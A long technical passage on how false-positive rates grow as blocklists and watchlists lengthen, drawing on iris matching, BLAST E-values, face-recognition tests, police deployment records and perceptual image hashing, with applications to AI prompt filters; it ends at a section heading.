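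According to the University of Cambridge's page, biometrics without such random codes lack this property. Developers of image hashes or text embeddings therefore have no reason to expect that moving the threshold will add as few misses as it does for irises.

The best scoring method can depend on the size of the list, so a method chosen on a small collection may be wrong for a large one. When eyelids cover much of an iris, the software has fewer bits to compare, and a close match is more likely to be luck. Daugman's 2007 paper tests a correction that requires a closer match when fewer bits are visible. On a NIST collection of a few thousand images, the correction roughly doubled the miss rate, and the software did better without it. In the 200 billion UAE comparisons, at a strict threshold, it cut false matches about 2,000-fold.

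### Sequence search builds list size into the score

Biologists faced the same problem as databases of DNA and protein sequences grew. Their standard tool, BLAST, looks for stretches of stored sequences that resemble a query and gives each alignment a score, S. As *Using BLAST to Teach “E-value-tionary” Concepts* explains, a larger database is more likely to contain good matches that are due to chance and not to shared ancestry. BLAST therefore reports an E-value with each score, which is the number of chance matches that would be expected to score at least as high. The formula, named after Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul, is:

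E = K·m·n·e^(−λS)

Here m is the length of the query, n is the total length of the database, and K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system. The product mn replaces the number of stored items because an alignment can begin at any position in the query and any position in the database. The factor e^(−λS) is an exponential tail, so the highest chance score follows a Gumbel distribution. *Estimating statistical significance of local protein profile-profile alignments* gives the probability of at least one chance match as 1 − e^(−E). This is the growth formula for false positives with E in place of Np.

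Suppose a biologist searches a database of 100 million amino acids with a protein of 250 amino acids, using typical constants of K = 0.041 and λ = 0.267. An alignment that scores 100 has an E-value of about 0.0026. If the database grows to a billion amino acids, the same alignment has an E-value of 0.026, because there are ten times as many places where it could occur by chance. An alignment must then score 108.6 to have an E-value of 0.0026, an increase of ln(10)/λ, or 8.6 points. Every further tenfold growth in the database adds the same amount.

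A safety filter could use the same method. For a query whose highest similarity is s, it would compute N·p(s), the number of stored items expected to match a harmless query that closely by chance, and block the query if that number were at most α. The required similarity would then rise automatically as the list grew. However, p(s) is hard to estimate far out in the tail. BLAST does this from theory, and some other search programs fit the tail to each query's own scores, but most safety filters do neither.

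Building list size into the score does not prevent the extra misses. AssayBLAST, a program that checks short DNA sequences used in laboratory tests, originally accepted only matches with an E-value of up to 1,000. A fixed E-value limit requires a better alignment as the database grows. *AssayBLAST v2* reports that with databases larger than 300 megabytes, the program missed matches to an 18-letter query that contained two or more mismatches, even if the user had asked for them. The developers first raised the limit to 100,000, which made many searches unnecessarily slow. The new version calculates the limit from the size of the database, so the limit rises as the database grows. The developers accept the additional chance matches because users want to find every match with a given number of mismatches.

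*Testing statistical significance scores of sequence comparison methods with structure similarity* points out that researchers have to recalculate E-values whenever a database grows, which can change earlier results. *iBLAST* reduces the computation by searching only the newly added sequences and correcting the old E-values for the larger database. The operator of a safety filter could update past decisions similarly, by comparing old queries with only the new items, keeping the higher of the old and new similarities, and recomputing N·p(s) with the new N. This works only if the filter logs the original similarity scores as well as the decisions.

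## When does the simple growth formula fail?

The growth formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, assumes that each of the N blocklist items has the same chance p of an accidental match, independently of the others. In real lists, stored items overlap, so many of them match the same queries, and some harmless queries resemble blocked content far more than others do. Both effects make the overall false positive rate lower than the formula predicts. But a few items may match far more queries than the rest, and the items operators add next year may differ from the current ones. Either can push the rate above an operator's forecast.

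### Near-duplicates and the effective number of comparisons

Suppose a blocklist of a million entries consists of 200,000 pictures, each stored in five slightly different versions, and p is one in 10 million. The formula gives a false positive rate of 9.5 percent. But if the five versions of a picture always match the same queries, the filter makes only 200,000 distinct comparisons, and the rate is 2.0 percent. The effective number of comparisons, which is how many independent comparisons would produce the same list-level rate, is then 200,000.

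An operator can measure this overlap by counting matches. Np is the average number of matches per harmless query. Dividing it by the average number of matches per wrongly blocked query gives the list-level rate exactly, whether or not the comparisons are independent. In the invented test described earlier, 20 matches fell on 18 queries, an average of 1.11 per blocked query. Np was 0.2 percent, and dividing that by 1.11 gives the observed rate of 0.18 percent.

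Extreme-value statistics has a similar measure for clustered events, the extremal index. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) describes it as the reciprocal of the expected cluster size above a high threshold, so a series whose extreme values typically arrive in threes has an index of 1/3. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) explains that multiplying the number of extreme values by the index gives the approximate number of independent clusters. The theory was developed for sequences in time, but the counting is the same for a blocklist, which has no such order. In the invented test, the index would be 0.9, so 20 matches would mean 18 blocked queries.

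Geneticists routinely use effective numbers. They test millions of positions in the genome for links to a disease, and these tests overlap because people tend to inherit neighboring positions together. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* (Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues, 2008) proposed counting one test for each block of correlated positions and one for each position outside a block. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* used a related method, in which software discards positions that their neighbors largely predict, and reduced 7,519,176 positions to 431,896 independent tests. This raised the Bonferroni limit for a single test 17-fold, from about 7 in a billion to 1.2 in 10 million.

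A blocklist could be treated the same way, by counting each group of near-duplicates as one comparison and each remaining item as one. If a list of a million items had as much overlap as the genetic data, the threshold in the earlier example with normal scores could fall from 6.00 to about 5.5, which would reduce the miss rate from 16 to 7 percent.

The overlap between two stored items' matches shrinks as the threshold gets stricter. If the items' similarity scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, 59 percent of the queries that match one item also match the other at a threshold of 2 standard deviations. The share falls to 26 percent at 4.75 and 16 percent at 6.00. At stricter thresholds, each item's matches depend more on small details that the other item lacks. An operator who measures overlap at a loose threshold, where matches are plentiful, will therefore overestimate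 it at the threshold the filter uses. Exact copies are the exception, since they share every match at any threshold.

### Hubs

Some items match far more queries than others. Aucouturier and Pachet (2008) studied an early example in *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives*. Their software for finding similar-sounding songs kept wrongly returning the same few songs, whatever the query. They called these songs hubs. In a collection of 15,460 songs, they listed each song's 100 nearest neighbors. A song appears on 100 of these lists on average, but "En Route Pour la Joie," by the French rock band Noir Désir, appeared on 4,090, more than a quarter of them. Most of the songs it was matched with sounded nothing like it.

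In *Hubs in Space* (2010), Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović explained where hubs come from. They generated 10,000 random points in spaces of different dimensions and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbors of the others. The average count is always five, and in three dimensions the counts stayed fairly close to it. In 100 dimensions, with normally distributed coordinates, a few points were among the five nearest neighbors of several hundred others, while most were among those of hardly any.

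Points that lie closer to the center than most appear on a great many lists because they are slightly closer to almost everything. With 100 normally distributed coordinates, nearly every point lies about 10 units from the center, because the random variation in so many coordinates averages out. Seen from the center, any two points also lie nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem two typical points are about √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, units apart. A point only 8.6 units from the center is about √(8.6² + 10²), or 13.2, units from a typical point. This difference of about one unit is large because distances between pairs have a standard deviation of only about 1. Radovanović and colleagues proved that the more central point's advantage grows with the number of dimensions.

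The study also covered 50 real datasets, most of which had hubs. Real data usually form clusters, and the hubs tended to be near the cluster centers. Hubness correlated more strongly with the number of dimensions in which the data really vary (0.80) than with the number of coordinates in each vector (0.62). Shortening an embedding may therefore not remove the hubs.

Current embeddings also have hubs. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) tested four image models and one audio model on 17 combinations of model and dataset. The most popular 1 percent of items appeared in nearest-neighbor lists between 4.4 and 16.6 times as often as the average item, compared with slightly more than twice as often when there are no hubs. Between 9 and 31 percent of items never appeared at all. Scaling every vector to the same length, as cosine similarity does in effect, reduced the average ratio for the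 most popular 1 percent only from 8.8 to 6.0. In theory, points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, because no point is more central than another, but real data are not spread evenly.

These results may not apply directly to safety filters, because they all count nearest neighbors, and every query has a nearest neighbor, however distant. A filter blocks a query only if that neighbor is within a fixed distance. Radovanović and colleagues write that hubness does not occur when a fixed distance defines the neighbors. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) says the same and notes that the reason is unclear.

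Under a fixed threshold, some items can match more often than others. In the 100-dimensional example, suppose the threshold is set so that a stored item 10 units from the center matches one random query in a million. An item 8.6 units from the center then matches about 120 in a million. Published hub counts poorly predict the size of this effect in a real filter, so an operator would have to measure match rates for individual items.

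The formula stays fairly accurate when items match harmless queries at different rates, because an operator can use their average rate. But an estimate of that average from a sample can miss the few items that match most often. Suppose 100 items in a list of a million each match one harmless query in 100,000, and the rest each match one in a billion. These 100 hubs cause about half of all the false positives. A developer who tests 1,000 randomly chosen items has a 90 percent chance of including no hubs. The developer would then predict a false positive rate of 0.1 percent for the full list, when the real rate is 0.2 percent.

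### Some queries are far more likely to match

Aucouturier and Pachet compared their hubs to a pattern in voice recognition, where researchers call people who are easy to impersonate "lambs" and people who are good at impersonating others "wolves." In a filter, a hub corresponds to a lamb, and a wolf is a harmless query that resembles many stored items, such as a security researcher's question about jailbreaks.

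Let p(q) be the chance that query q matches a given stored item. If the comparisons for any one query are independent, its chance of being blocked is 1 − (1 − p(q))^N, and the list-level rate is the average over queries:

list-level false positive rate = average over q of [1 − (1 − p(q))^N]

Using the average p in the growth formula overestimates the false positive rate, because averaging treats the repeated matches of a few queries as if they were spread across all queries.

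Suppose 1 percent of harmless queries are hard negatives, with a p of one in 100,000, and the other 99 percent are ordinary queries, with a p of one in a billion:

| Stored items (N) | Hard negatives blocked | Ordinary queries blocked | Overall rate | Rate predicted from average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.001% | 0.096% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.64% | 1.0% |
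| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 64% |

With a million items, the overall false positive rate is about 1.1 percent, well below the 9.6 percent calculated from the average p. But the filter blocks nearly every hard negative. If these queries come mostly from the same people, such as security researchers, the filter is useless to them.

An operator watching only the overall rate might also wrongly conclude that list size eventually stops mattering. The rate rises almost tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 items, as the formula predicts, but less than doubles between 100,000 and a million, because most of the hard negatives are already blocked. Growth then speeds up again as ordinary queries become the main source of new false positives. By 100 million items, the filter would block about 9.5 percent of ordinary queries.

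Either differences between queries or near-duplicates could explain why false alarms in the memory-store test described earlier grew more slowly than the formula predicts. The match records would help distinguish the two, because near-duplicates produce blocked queries that match several versions of the same item, while a hard negative may match many largely unrelated items.

### Groups of people

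Face recognition researchers have studied in detail how the risk of a false match varies from person to person. The software tends to rate faces as more similar when people share the same sex, age and ethnic origin, so a person's risk depends on who is on the list.

NIST extends the growth formula to cover this. Let FMRᵢⱼ be the false match rate when the software compares someone from group i with an enrolled person from group j, and let nⱼ be the number of people from group j on the list. The false positive rate for someone in group i is then:

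FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ nⱼ

The approximation holds when the rates are small. The match rates form a matrix, with a row for each group of people searched and a column for each group enrolled. Multiplying this matrix by a vector of the list's composition gives each group's false positive rate. Multiplying each rate by the number of searches for that group gives the number of people wrongly matched.

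If every entry in the matrix is the same, the sum becomes Np again and the list's composition makes no difference. NIST writes that this is widely considered to hold for fingerprints and irises. At the other extreme, false matches occur only within groups, and each person's risk depends only on how many members of their own group are on the list. Faces fall in between. NIST notes that the model does not apply to search programs that hold the false positive rate constant as the list grows, and that these programs also reduce the differences between groups.

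A system with the same error rates for two groups in one-to-one comparisons can have very different rates for them when it searches a list. *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch) gives an example in which both groups have a false match rate of 0.05 percent within the group and 0.001 percent across groups. On a list of 1,000 people split evenly between them, both groups have a false positive rate of 22.5 percent. If 900 of the 1,000 come from one group, that group's rate rises to 36 percent and the other's falls to 6 percent.

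They then tested the model on real faces. They selected passport-style pictures of about 13,000 people from MORPH, an academic collection of face photographs, after removing twins, duplicates and mislabeled images. They compared the faces with ArcFace, an open-source program, at a threshold that gave an overall false match rate of 0.1 percent. The rate varied widely by sex and skin tone. It was 0.414 percent between women, 0.115 percent between men and 0.031 percent between a woman and a man. It was 0.166 percent between dark-skinned people, 0.021 percent between light-skinned people and 0.004 percent across the two groups.

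The researchers built lists of up to 2,000 people with different mixes of sex and skin color, and repeated each test ten times. These are the results for lists of 1,000, calculated from their published match rates and the gaps they report between model and measurement:

| Women on the list | Women: predicted | Women: measured | Men: predicted | Men: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 76% | 33% | 23% |
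| 50% | 89% | 66% | 52% | 39% |
| 10% | 50% | 39% | 66% | 50% |

The false positive rates are very high because a false match rate of 0.1 percent is far too loose for searching 1,000 people. But the list's composition clearly affects them. Women falsely matched one another more than three times as often as men did, yet men had the higher false positive rate on a list that was 90 percent men.

The model overestimated the rate for both sexes, by up to 24 percentage points. One would expect this if people within each group also differ, so that false matches fall repeatedly on the same few people, although the study did not test that explanation. The model also overestimated the rate for dark-skinned people, but it underestimated the rate for light-skinned people, by as much as 13.7 points on a list of 2,000 that was 90 percent light-skinned.

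With the published match rates, the union bound allows a false positive rate of at most 39 percent for light-skinned people with that list, but the measured rate was about 46 percent. Neither overlap nor differences between people can explain a rate above the bound, so the one-to-one test must have underestimated how often these people matched those on the list. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that the group's low starting rate or a few unusually similar strangers in the data may be the cause.

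They conclude that the model predicts the rates imprecisely but the ratio between groups very accurately. Their figures support this better for sex than for skin color. On an evenly split list of 1,000, the model predicts that women's rate will be 1.7 times men's, which matches the measured ratio. For dark-skinned and light-skinned people, it predicts a ratio of 4.9, but the measured ratio was about 2.5.

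A prompt filter could use the same matrix with topics in place of groups of people. If most of the stored attacks concern malware, the filter will block harmless prompts from programmers more often than from cooks, even if the overall false positive rate is low.

### How unusual can one person be?

Nearly all irises behave alike as queries. Daugman and Downing compared each of 316,250 irises with 316,250 others, about 100 billion comparisons, and plotted a separate distribution of distances for each iris. The distributions were almost identical, and about three-quarters of them had an average distance between 0.452 and 0.457. Fewer than 1 percent of irises departed meaningfully from the common pattern.

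The software's correction for the number of visible bits might have hidden real differences between people. So Daugman and Downing turned it off and used only the 4 billion comparisons that involved nearly the same number of bits. That left the 250,000 or so irises behind the figures given earlier, which the full breakdown extends:

| False match rate compared with the overall rate | Share of irises |
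|---|---|
| More than 2 times | 12% |
| More than 3 times | 4% |
| More than 5 times | 0.57% |
| More than 10 times | 0.0036% |

The last row amounts to nine irises. By contrast, the hard negatives in the invented example matched 10,000 times as often as ordinary queries. The growth formula works well when differences in match rate are as small as those between irises.

The test used a loose threshold because false matches at stricter ones were too rare to count for each iris. Differences between individuals could be larger at the stricter thresholds that border systems use, because a small shift in a distribution has its greatest proportional effect far out in the tail. Daugman and Downing suggest that a separate distribution may be advisable for people at the extremes.

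### New items are not a random sample

The formula also assumes that p stays the same as the list grows, which requires new items to resemble the old ones. But operators add what their analysts and users report, which tends to come from wherever attackers are currently active. Attackers have a reason to disguise their prompts as ordinary requests, so new entries may lie closer to harmless queries than old ones did. Widening a list's scope can have the same effect. For example, when the counter-terrorism database described earlier began to include attackers' manifestos, it took in texts that journalists and researchers quote.

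If newer items have a higher average p than older ones, past growth in false positives will understate future growth. The higher p is an inference from how operators build their lists, not a measured result. Suppose a list has 100,000 items with an average p of one in a billion, which gives a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. An operator who doubles the list would expect a rate of 0.02 percent. If the new items have an average p of one in 100 million, the rate will be about 0.11 percent, or 11 times the old one.

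The face data show a similar effect. At the match rates Drozdowski and colleagues found, adding 100 women to a watchlist adds an average of 0.41 false matches to each search for a woman, 13 times the 0.03 added to the same search by adding 100 men.

Overlap between entries has the opposite effect. If attackers keep varying one prompt, many of the new entries will match harmless queries that the filter already blocks, so they will add little to the overall false positive rate. Either effect could be stronger on a given list, and the number of entries is not enough to determine which.

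## What have face and fingerprint watchlists shown?

Police forces and border agencies have searched growing lists of people for years, and police forces and independent testers publish error counts. The stored items are photographs or fingerprints of known people, and each person scanned is a query. A false positive occurs when the system wrongly matches a stranger to someone on the list, which specialists call the gallery or watchlist.

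### Software that scales with the list, and software that doesn't

Most face search programs follow the growth formula, and NIST cites one from the developer SenseTime as an example. A minority keep a constant false positive rate by stabilizing the upper tail of the scores that strangers receive. NIST's example of these is a program from the developer NEC.

Suppose two face recognition programs each wrongly match one stranger in 10,000 when the gallery holds 1,000 people. The first program's false positive rate grows in proportion to the gallery, so with 100,000 people it will wrongly match about one stranger in 100. The second will still wrongly match one in 10,000, because in effect it demands a closer match as the gallery grows. It therefore misses more people who are in the gallery, and isn't necessarily better at telling faces apart. Operators who test at one gallery size can't predict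 the false positive rate at another without knowing which kind of program they have.

### Twelve million faces

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) evaluated programs that developers had submitted in 2018, using them to search a gallery of 12 million people built from American police mugshots. It measured two ways of using the programs. In an investigation, the software always returns its closest candidates, whatever their scores, and a person reviews them. In automatic identification, it returns a candidate only if the score reaches a threshold.

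List size hardly matters for finding the right person in an investigation. When the gallery grew from 640,000 people to 12 million, the share of searches in which NEC's most accurate program failed to rank the right person first rose only from 0.26 to 0.31 percent. The results look very different once a threshold has to keep strangers out. These are miss rates for each developer's programs with 12 million people enrolled, one photograph each:

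| Developer | Right person not ranked first (no threshold) | Misses at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.31% | 5.8% |
| Yitu | 0.55% | 11.1% |
| Microsoft | 0.52% | 15.6% |

In most of these misses, the software did rank the right person first, but with a score too low to pass the threshold.

NIST also enrolled all 26.1 million photographs it had of these people. With that gallery, NEC's program could cut false positives to about one in 400 searches before its misses began to climb steeply. That rate requires a per-item false match rate of about one in 10 billion. NIST found that beyond that point, poor or old photographs of the right person score no higher than good photographs of a twin or a lookalike. A few people appear in the gallery under two identities, so some apparent false positives are really correct matches.

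The programs have improved greatly since 2018, but this problem remains. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, NIST's Grother (2026) still listed mislabeled identities, twins and siblings as the causes of high scores between supposedly different people in a gallery of 12 million.

Identical twins cause false positives that a stricter threshold can't easily remove. About 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins, according to Grother. If a gallery covered a random tenth of the population, about 0.07 percent of the people outside it would have an identical twin inside. If the software matched every such pair, twins alone would produce a false positive rate of about 0.07 percent, most of a 0.1 percent target, and doubling the gallery would double that rate.

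Fingerprint searches don't have this problem, because identical twins have different prints. NIST tested searches with both index fingers against 1.6 million records, and the developer Neurotechnology reports that its program missed 0.02 percent of true matches, fewer than three in about 10,000. The miss rate was the same whether NIST limited false positives to 1 percent, 0.5 percent or 0.1 percent, so tightening the match threshold to offset a tenfold longer list would add no measurable misses, much as with the best iris programs.

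### A controlled test in the street

Mugshots show cooperative subjects in good light, but live facial recognition, which British police use to look for wanted people in crowds, has to work with whatever images the camera captures. The most careful test of it comes from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using.

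NPL recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies that supply film extras. Most of the younger ones were police cadets. In July and August 2022, the recruits walked through the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The police left them off the real watchlists. NPL saved the video and later ran it through the software with its own watchlists.

To measure false positives, it used a list of 178,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people, none of them volunteers. Any match between a volunteer and this list was therefore an error. NPL ignored matches to other passers-by, because it couldn't know who they were. That left about 4,000 passes by volunteers. To measure misses, it added the volunteers' own photographs to the list:

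| Threshold | Misses | False positives, 178,000 images (measured) | False positives, 10,000 images (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 21% | none | under 0.004% |

The software's default threshold is 0.60. When NPL relaxed the settings that decide which faces are clear enough to compare, misses at this threshold fell to 11 percent and false positives rose slightly, to 0.30 percent. Mansfield uses these settings for the study's main estimates, which are false positive rates of one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

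Those two estimates depend on the growth formula. NPL measured false positives only with the full list of 178,000 images, then divided by the ratio of list sizes, which is 17.8 for the 10,000-image list. This is reasonable if the software's false positive rate grows in proportion to the list. But NEC, which makes NeoFace V4, also made the program NIST cited as an example of a rate that stays constant. That was a different program, and NeoFace V4 may well behave differently. If its rate did stay constant, the false positive rate with 10,000 images would be about 0.30 percent, not 0.017 percent. A second run with a shorter list would have shown whether the rate depends on list size.

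The percentages are based on few false positives, which involved even fewer volunteers. At 0.62, both false positives involved the same volunteer. At 0.60, under the relaxed settings, twelve false positives involved seven volunteers. In a related test with still photographs, one volunteer matched five different strangers at scores above 0.60, and NPL could not explain why. Because the 4,000 passes came from only 405 people, they provide less evidence than passes by 4,000 different people would, and a different 405 might have produced a noticeably different rate.

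Better software can lower the false positive rate even when the watchlist grows. With watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, earlier versions of NeoFace had a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent and missed about 28 percent of people on the list. The newer version has an estimated false positive rate of 0.017 percent with 10,000 images, about a sixth of the earlier rate on a list at least two and a half times as long.

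### What police forces report

London's watchlists have kept growing. When NPL ran its test, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) had never used a list of more than 10,000 images. In 2026, its lists ranged from 14,874 to 18,800 images, with most above 17,000, according to the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The Met used a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment.

The record covers almost 300 deployments between January 6 and October 16, in which cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces. The system raised about 2,880 alerts, and the police confirmed 17 of them as false. That is about one false alert for every 270,000 faces, compared with one in 1,000 for the early software on much shorter lists. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives a similar false alert rate for the Met in the previous year, 0.0003 percent of more than three million faces, or about one in 330,000.

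The actual false-alert rate for 2026 could be somewhat higher, because the Met lists about 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be about one in 70,000, which is still low.

These figures don't show that list size no longer affects false alerts, because the Met's lists varied too little during 2026 for 17 false alerts to reveal any effect. The force also uses a stricter threshold than the default, and by NPL's figures, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 increases misses from 15 to 21 percent. The Met doesn't record misses, since the police can't count wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognize.

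Applying the growth formula to the Met's 17 false alerts, from 4.6 million faces and lists of about 18,000 images, gives a rough per-item false match rate of one in 5 billion. If false alerts grow in proportion to the list and new entries resemble the old ones, the Met could lengthen its watchlist to about 5 million images before false alerts reached 0.1 percent of faces. At that rate, a busy camera that scans 40,000 faces in a day would raise 40 false alerts.

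Other British forces report similarly few errors, from smaller samples. In January 2026, Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and raised 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system with the Met's error rate would have about an even chance of making no mistakes on that many faces, so the result is weak evidence that Sussex's system is more accurate.

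In a facial recognition trial, the British Transport Police had one false match among more than 500,000 faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial led to no arrests directly from facial recognition. A very low false positive rate doesn't measure whether a system finds the people on its watchlist.

Police forces and newspapers often quote a different figure, the share of alerts that are false. In London, this fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to the local news site South West Londoner, and was about 0.6 percent in the 2026 record. This share is a poor measure of the effect of list size, because a longer watchlist produces more correct alerts as well as more false ones. If both doubled, the share would stay the same, but twice as many innocent people would be stopped. The share also depends on where the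 cameras are, because a street with few wanted people produces few correct alerts.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2025 report involved Black people. The force called this imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Mansfield had found a significant imbalance in the same direction at low thresholds, but not at 0.60 or above.

### Wrongful stops and arrests

Even rare false alerts can have serious consequences. London officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after the system mistook him for someone on the watchlist. He showed them several identity documents, but they demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, according to South West Londoner. Thompson has since brought a legal challenge. Police are supposed to catch the software's mistakes before they harm anyone, but here the officers trusted the alert over his documents.

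The best-known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States came from investigative searches, which have no threshold. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after the software wrongly linked each of them to a photograph of a suspect. These searches return candidates even when the suspect isn't in the gallery. As Grother points out, the false positive rate for such suspects is therefore 100 percent. Catching the error depends on the person who reviews the results.

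Grother discusses the Parks case as a problem of photo quality, not gallery size. But a larger gallery can also make this kind of mistake more likely. The highest similarity score among people who aren't the suspect rises with the size of the gallery, so the best wrong candidate from 12 million people will usually look more like the suspect than the best from 10,000. This makes the reviewer's comparison harder, and people are already poor at comparing unfamiliar faces.

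### Can several matchers replace the threshold?

An investigator would benefit from knowing whether the suspect is in the gallery at all. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to decide this without a threshold. The study ran the same search on ten matchers and accepted the result only if all ten ranked the same person first. The matchers should all find the same face if the suspect is enrolled, but tend to pick different lookalikes otherwise.

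The ten matchers were copies of AdaFace, a face recognition model that works well on poor images, and differed only in the random starting values of their training. The researchers used mugshots of 12,926 Black men from MORPH, an academic collection that Drozdowski and colleagues also used. They built five galleries of 2,500 to 12,500 people, with two photographs of each person, and four more with between one and four photographs of each of the 12,926 men.

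They then searched these galleries with photographs of 2,123 men at four levels of quality: the original mugshots, and copies that were moderately blurred, reduced to 18 by 18 pixels, or reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The nine galleries and four quality levels gave 36 combinations.

For comparison, the researchers tested two ways of using a threshold. They set the first once, at 0.495, using clear photographs and a gallery of 12,926 people, and never changed it. They retuned the second for each of the 36 combinations so that its two error rates were about equal. No real operator could do this, because it requires knowing in advance which suspects are enrolled, but it shows the best balance a threshold could achieve. In this table, each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false positive rate:

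| Photograph searched | People enrolled | Fixed threshold | Retuned threshold | Ten matchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,500 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 8.3% |
| Original | 12,500 | 0.2% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 0% / 6.1% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 2,500 | 67% / 0% | 6.3% / 6.5% | 8.6% / 4.1% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 12,500 | 67% / 0% | 10.5% / 10.6% | 15.7% / 3.5% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 2,500 | 99% / 0% | 28% / 28% | 54% / 2.8% |
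| 14 by 14 pixels | 12,500 | 99% / 0% | 36% / 35% | 67% / 1.6% |

Image quality mattered far more than gallery size over this range. With 12,500 people enrolled, replacing the original photographs with the smallest ones raised both error rates at the retuned threshold from 0.2 percent to about 35 percent. Enrolling five times as many people raised the error rates by about 0.1 percentage points for the original photographs and by 7 or 8 points for the smallest. The best threshold also depended more on image quality. With 12,500 people enrolled, it fell from 0.495 for clear photographs to 0.322 for the smallest, while enrolling five times as many people changed it by less than 0.03 at any quality level.

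The effect of a longer list also depends on photo quality. The extra people did almost no harm when the photographs were clear, because true matches scored far above any stranger. On tiny photographs, true matches scored about as high as chance ones, and each additional lookalike made the two harder to tell apart.

The fixed threshold produced no measurable false positives on poor photographs, but only because it rejected almost everyone, including nearly all the enrolled men. An operator who monitored only false positives would have thought the system was working perfectly. Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face scoring high against a different person, and says that turning the head away from the camera raises false matches as well as misses.

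Unusually, the method based on agreement among the ten matchers produced fewer false positives as the gallery grew. Pangelinan and colleagues explain that a small gallery contains fewer lookalikes for the matchers to disagree about. On the smallest photographs, when the method correctly decided that a suspect was enrolled, it picked the right man at least 97 percent of the time. The retuned threshold did so only 66 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the gallery.

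Without any tuning, the method's overall accuracy on degraded photographs was within 1.3 percentage points of the retuned threshold's. On clear photographs it was worse than either threshold. With a gallery of 12,500, it wrongly accepted about 6 percent of unenrolled men, compared with 0.2 percent for the fixed threshold. That might be acceptable in an investigation, where a detective checks each lead, but not when scanning a crowd. At 6 percent, the 4.6 million faces the Met scanned in 2026 would have produced more than 270,000 false alerts.

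An operator could use fewer matchers to reduce misses, but false positives would rise. With the smallest photographs and 12,500 people, using two matchers instead of ten lowered the miss rate from 67 to 43 percent but raised the false positive rate from 1.6 to about 25 percent.

It is also unclear whether the decline in false positives would continue. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that a much larger gallery might contain someone so similar to the suspect that all ten matchers wrongly select that person. Their largest gallery held about 52,000 photographs, while NIST's held roughly 500 times as many. The matchers' shared design and training data could make the same error more likely across all ten, and the study didn't test a more varied set of matchers.

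The finding that picture quality matters more than list size has the same limit. It comes from a test that used a fivefold range of gallery sizes, artificially degraded pictures and a single demographic group. NIST's 2019 results suggest that quality still matters a great deal with millions of people enrolled. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, most of the leading programs missed about three times as many people in pictures from cheap webcams as in mugshots. But blocklists can grow more than a hundredfold, and a fivefold test can't rule out a large effect from growth on that scale.

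## What have image-hash matching and deduplication systems shown?

Image-hash systems search much longer lists than police watchlists, and one research group has measured how their false positives grow with list size. For the best hash function tested, false positives grew almost in proportion to the list, as the growth formula predicts. But unrelated pictures matched thousands of times more often than expected from the length of their hash codes.

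### How PDQ compares two images

PDQ, Meta's open-source hash function, turns each image into 256 bits. According to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021), it converts the image to grayscale, reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to fine texture. It keeps 256 numbers that describe broad patterns, then writes a 1 for each number above their median and a 0 for the rest. Resizing and recompression mainly affect fine texture, so most of the bits stay the same.

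The filter compares these hashes by Hamming distance, as with average hashing, but no single threshold is standard. vPDQ, a version for video, treats two frames as a match if they differ in at most 31 bits, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). Jain and colleagues tested much looser thresholds of 70, 85 and 90.

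If the hash bits of unrelated images behaved like coin tosses, two hashes would differ in 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that they differ in 70 or fewer would be about 1 in 8 trillion. A filter with a list as long as NCMEC's, which has 12.1 million hashes, would then wrongly block only about one harmless upload in 650,000.

### The measured growth curve

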